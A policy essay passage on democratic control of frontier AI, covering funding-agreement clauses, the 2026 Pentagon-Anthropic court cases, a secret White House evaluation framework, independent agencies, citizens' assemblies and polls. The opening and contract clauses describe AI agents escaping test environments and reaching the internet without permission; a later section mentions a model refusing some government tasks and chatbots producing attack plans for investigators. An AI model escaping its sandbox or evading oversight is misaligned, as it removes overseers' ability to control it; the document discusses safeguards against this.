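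The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that several safeguards had failed at once, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. An automatic halt is the simplest mechanism and the one most likely to have prevented the breach. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A similar rule would have stopped the tests on 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet without permission, and nobody would have had to guess what the agents would do in July. The tests would have stayed stopped until a named person had explained the escape in writing.

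### What a funding agreement should contain

A government can write most of these powers into its funding contract with a developer, without waiting for a new law. The contract would need at least the clauses below, in which the numbers are suggestions.

- **Decisions.** A named executive signs a record before each large training run, each release and each use of agents outside a closed environment. The company may not punish anyone who objects.
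- **Evaluators.** A separate public body chooses them and pays them from a common fund. They see incident logs and internal messages, interview staff in private, and may not work for the developer for two years after they leave.
- **Publication.** Evaluators publish without the developer's approval. The developer can remove only trade secrets and security details, and the regulator sees the full text.
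- **Incidents.** The developer reports any model that leaves its test environment or enters an outside system within 72 hours, whether or not it did any harm.
- **Automatic halt.** Such an escape stops the tests involved until the developer has explained it in writing and an evaluator has accepted the explanation.
- **Investigations.** After a serious incident, the investigators set their own period and scope.
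- **Emergency stop.** The regulator can stop a listed activity for up to 14 days, and only an independent panel can extend the stop. The developer can appeal to a court, and both sides rehearse a shutdown every year.
- **Checking.** The developer does not begin training its next large model until it has finished the reviews that the agreement lists for the last one.
- **Payment.** Money arrives in stages, after the regulator has certified that the developer met each condition. The funder cannot waive a condition.
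- **Penalties.** A serious breach costs the developer a share of its latest quarterly revenue, as well as earlier payments. The developer places part of that sum with a third party at the start, so that the government does not have to sue for it.
- **Lobbying.** The developer publishes its position on every AI safety bill that it tries to influence.
- **Liability.** Compliance with the agreement does not protect the developer from lawsuits by people it harms.
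- **Leaving.** A developer that repays the money remains under supervision for every model the money helped to train. The same duties pass to any buyer, subsidiary or foreign partner that receives those models.

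## How to keep public control democratic

A funding agreement gives powers to "the government", but in practice a particular minister, agency head or president holds them. In 2026 the US executive branch used its power over AI companies several times, usually without published rules. One of its targets was Anthropic, the company that had given up the most business to keep its safety limits.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

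American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction in its terms and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

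On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats amounted to treating the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth barred every military contractor from doing any business with it. The Pentagon's only written justification is a four-page memo dated 2 March. Emil Michael, the official who wrote it, emailed Amodei two days later about new contract wording and said "I think we are very close here".

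The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
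| Ruling | Anthropic was not a risk, and officials had punished it for its public criticism | Anthropic was a risk, and the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions |
| Effect | Blocks the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and defence contract work |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier. She objected to the wider punishment, which reached civilian agencies and barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic even outside their military work. The appeals court took a broader view of the government's power. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the two judges in the majority considered training limits into Claude a form of manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive.

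The courts also described the facts differently. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal of some tasks for government users. Judge Lin found that the military limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests or switch the model off. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

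The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument, which is that voters elect the president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Amodei, however, had told the Pentagon that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. If he is right, a contract allowing "all lawful uses" leaves decisions about such surveillance to whichever official holds the contract. Congress could pass a law settling how AI may be used in surveillance and how much control suppliers keep, but an under-secretary and a chief executive negotiated these questions by email instead.

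The September ruling makes it harder for a government to fund developers committed to safety. A safety contract may require a developer to train its model to refuse certain tasks, and the Pentagon can now treat that training as a reason to exclude the developer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a security threat.

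In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse, according to Foretek (2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

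### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to design a way of examining frontier models before release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", and developers can choose to hand these over up to 30 days before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, which gave companies reason to doubt that cooperation was optional.

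On 4 August the White House went through the finished framework, or something close to it, with the leading companies. It does not plan to publish the framework. Outsiders know its contents through unnamed people who attended or heard about the meeting, whose accounts Nolan (2026) collects in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but apparently defines neither term. Open-weight models seem to fall outside it, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. During a review, the developer's own employees may have only limited access to the model.

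Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or the list of "trusted partners" who get early access. If these are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats similar companies alike.

People who otherwise disagree about AI policy objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who wants federal rules, said oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models the government has approved.

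### Dismissing the heads of independent agencies

American legislators have often tried to protect regulators from politics by creating independent commissions. The five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) served seven-year terms, and a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed two Democratic members in March 2025 without alleging any of these.

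On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that courts had once applied broadly to protect the members of other boards (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who carry out the law use the president's power, so the president must be able to remove them. Otherwise, he argued, the officials would not be accountable to the president, or the president to the people.

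That is also an argument for democratic control, because commissioners whom nobody can dismiss do not answer to voters either. But an election is an imprecise way to judge one decision about one AI model, and a president in a second term cannot run again.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing AI developers through an independent oversight body, an idea that leading AI companies endorsed in 2023. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) concludes that, after the ruling, Congress can no longer protect such a body from the president. Congress also cannot give the job to the Federal Reserve, the central bank. According to Jones Day (2026), the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors but stated that Congress may not give it regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

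If a separate body used executive power to certify a developer's safety conditions, it would still depend on the president, even if its leaders had fixed terms. Congress could choose other designs.

| Design | Who can remove its leaders | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal agency with published rules | The president, at any time | Test, license and stop models | Political pressure |
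| Inspectors who work for Congress | Congress | Examine and report | Cannot stop anything |
| Private auditors with long contracts or licences | Their own boards | Test models and publish results | May favour whoever pays them |
| State regulators | Governors or state law | Enforce state rules | Federal law may override them |

The second design already exists in the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose investigators got four chatbots to produce plans for attacks. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that for this reason he may not carry out the law himself, so an AI inspectorate set up the same way could report a danger to Congress, but someone else would have to act on it.

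Wilf-Townsend prefers the third, with a federal agency above the auditors. He points out that a president could not dismiss an auditor's leaders by letter. He also cites an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors, who systematically understated pollution. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and checked their work, reports became more accurate and pollution fell. That is good evidence for paying AI evaluators from a common fund, though pollution is much easier to measure than a frontier model is to judge.

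The states offer some independence from Washington. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. But the FTC, now under the president's control, has since asserted that federal law overrides some state AI laws, according to Lawfare.

Presidents once had to give a legal reason for dismissing a commissioner and risked losing in court, but now they do not. This change matters even if, as Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* argues, commissioners always had reason to please presidents and their independence was partly an illusion.

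### The case against government control

Thierer would keep the government out of AI ownership altogether. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls public stakes and profit-sharing deals "soft" versions of nationalisation. He argues that markets discover which products and methods work by letting many firms try, whereas a government that owns part of the industry must decide in advance which firms and technical approaches to support. He also fears that government ownership would threaten free speech, since governments have used control over communications technology to restrict it. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

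David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, has accused Anthropic of frightening officials into adopting rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. He has also warned of "Orwellian" AI, which would change its answers to suit the people in power. A government that funds or owns a model could more easily demand such changes. In July 2025 the administration Sacks advised ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met its own standard of ideological neutrality.

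These are strong reasons not to give officials open-ended power over AI companies, but weaker reasons to leave matters as they are, because the executive already has much of that power. In 2026 it cut off a product with an export order and tried to drive a supplier out of the defence industry, though it owned no shares in the company. Refusing to fund AI developers would not have prevented either action, but a law could have, by stating the grounds on which officials may act, whom they must notify and how a company can appeal. Thierer's complaint about secret licensing also supports such a law.

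Public funding adds to the government's power over developers, since an official can threaten to withhold it. A legislature that wants to fund developers should therefore first pass the limits on the executive. Otherwise, the threat of losing funds will give developers another reason to obey officials' private demands.

### Legislatures, courts and secret work

A legislature's first means of control is the budget, but this works only if the executive spends the money as lawmakers intended. The Commerce Department turned grants for Intel into shares in the company. In September 2025 the Supreme Court also let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved. Lawmakers could make an AI fund harder to redirect by approving it one year at a time, naming the purpose of each payment and voiding any change of purpose made without a new vote. However, yearly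 approval also lets a hostile majority punish a laboratory or an evaluator. It suits payments to developers better than the budget of the body that tests them, which needs money for several years.

Legislatures outside the United States can still use fixed terms. Britain's chief auditor serves for ten years and can be removed only at the request of both Houses of Parliament. In the United States, Congress can still require a president to explain a dismissal, though presidents may ignore the rule. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

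Courts protected Anthropic fairly quickly in one case, with Judge Lin blocking the government's measures by late March, about a month after Trump's announcement. In the other case, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's action. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war. The Commerce Department's access order in June lasted only eighteen days, which would have left a court little time to rule. A law could help by requiring officials to give a judge their reasons, in secret if necessary, within a few days of stopping a model.

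Some decisions about AI will have to stay secret, and legislators then need to inspect those decisions on the public's behalf, not just be notified of them. For example, Hegseth wrote to several congressional committees about the Anthropic designation, as the law required, but Judge Lin found that his letters did not describe what milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

Experience with intelligence agencies shows that a committee inspecting AI work would need its own technical staff, direct access to test results and incident logs, and the right to publish after a fixed delay unless the government has shown a specific danger. Staff of the US Senate's intelligence committee read more than six million pages of CIA records about the interrogation of prisoners, and in December 2014 the committee published a summary of roughly 500 pages. During the inquiry, CIA officers searched computers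 that the staff were using. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election.

### Citizens' assemblies and public input

Elected representatives seldom campaign on how an AI model should behave, so some developers and governments have asked the public directly. In the best-known experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested in 2023 whether ordinary people could write the principles, or "constitution", for Constitutional AI.

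About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, used an online tool called Polis to propose statements about how an AI should behave and vote on one another's. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, and the organisers kept statements that had wide support across the groups. They then rewrote these as principles and trained a model on them.

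About half of the ideas in the public's list matched Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on balanced, objective answers and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's principles did as well on mathematics and language tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and users found the two about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and religion.

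The experiment shows that a company can train a model on public input without making it less capable. The public's input had little effect on the product, however. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the experiment, about respecting disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic had chosen the question, the participants and the rules for merging statements, and had not promised to use the result.

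Later exercises varied in how much they could change.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's digital ministry, 2024 | About 450 people, recruited by text messages to random phone numbers | Discussed fraudulent online advertisements, many made with AI, in small groups | A law that July made platforms identify advertisers, though ministers already wanted to act |
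| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | Met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for Europe | Advisory, and it ended after the European Parliament had passed the AI Act |
| OpenAI's survey on model behaviour, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Compared possible answers, which OpenAI checked against its published rules | OpenAI changed some rules and declined or postponed other changes |

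Citizens' assemblies on other subjects have had more influence when politicians agreed beforehand on how they would handle the recommendations. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee took up their report, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised 150 citizens that he would pass on their climate proposals "without a filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

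*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes giving the public more power over riskier AI systems. Low-risk systems would require only consultation, medium-risk systems would go to citizens' panels, and affected groups could veto decisions about high-risk systems. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a clear method for choosing legitimate representatives. The plan would also take six years to cover even medium-risk systems, while AI methods change within months.

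An assembly could decide questions of value that stay the same from one model to the next, but not whether a training run is safe this week. For example, it could decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens, or how much risk a country should accept for faster medical progress. Both questions would suit an American assembly whose recommendations Congress had promised to put to a vote.

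### Opinion polls

Polls are cheaper than assemblies and reach more people, and they consistently find support for regulating AI. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Twenty-one per cent said too far and 58% said not far enough.

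In the same survey, Pew found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Many Americans therefore want the government to regulate AI but do not trust it to do so well. That distrust matters for public ownership too. The Verasight poll found wide support for taking half of AI companies' stock, but it does not settle who should vote the shares, and whoever votes them determines whether the public gains any control. A newsletter that supports a pause publicised the poll, so the figures deserve the same caution as a company's own surveys.

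The wording of a poll question can change the result a great deal. In an American experiment in 1940, 62% of one group said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said it should forbid them. People also give opinions on things they know nothing about. When researchers in Cincinnati asked in the 1970s about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third of respondents gave one.

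Polls are also weak authority because respondents don't have to weigh AI safety against other uses of the same money, hear the other side, or live with having voted for a mistake. A government can use polls to see that a subject deserves a vote, but it should not claim a mandate for a particular plan from them. Otherwise, officials could commission a question that gives the answer they want.

### Signs that control has slipped

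Public control can weaken even while every institution exists in name. People outside government can see most of the warning signs, and several had appeared in the United States by December 2026.

| Sign | Evidence in the United States |
|---|---|
| Developers follow rules that the public cannot read | Yes, since the White House kept its August framework private |
| Officials punish a developer for criticising them | A district court found this in August; the appeals court rejected the same charge in its own case |
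| Similar companies get different treatment without a stated reason | Disputed; the June access order named only Anthropic, but officials also asked OpenAI to limit a model |
| Legislators receive notices without reasons | Yes, in the Anthropic designation |
| The executive uses money for something the legislature did not approve | Arguably, when grants for Intel became shares |
| Testers lose their jobs after unwelcome findings | No known case, though CAISI's new director was reportedly out after four days |
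| Emergency orders have no end date | The government lifted the June access controls in under three weeks, but Hegseth's designation had no end date |

Punishing critics is the most serious of these signs for safety. The public learns about dangerous models mainly from developers, evaluators and employees, who will report less if they expect the government to retaliate. A government that has lost their trust would have to rely on its own testers, whom the president can dismiss.
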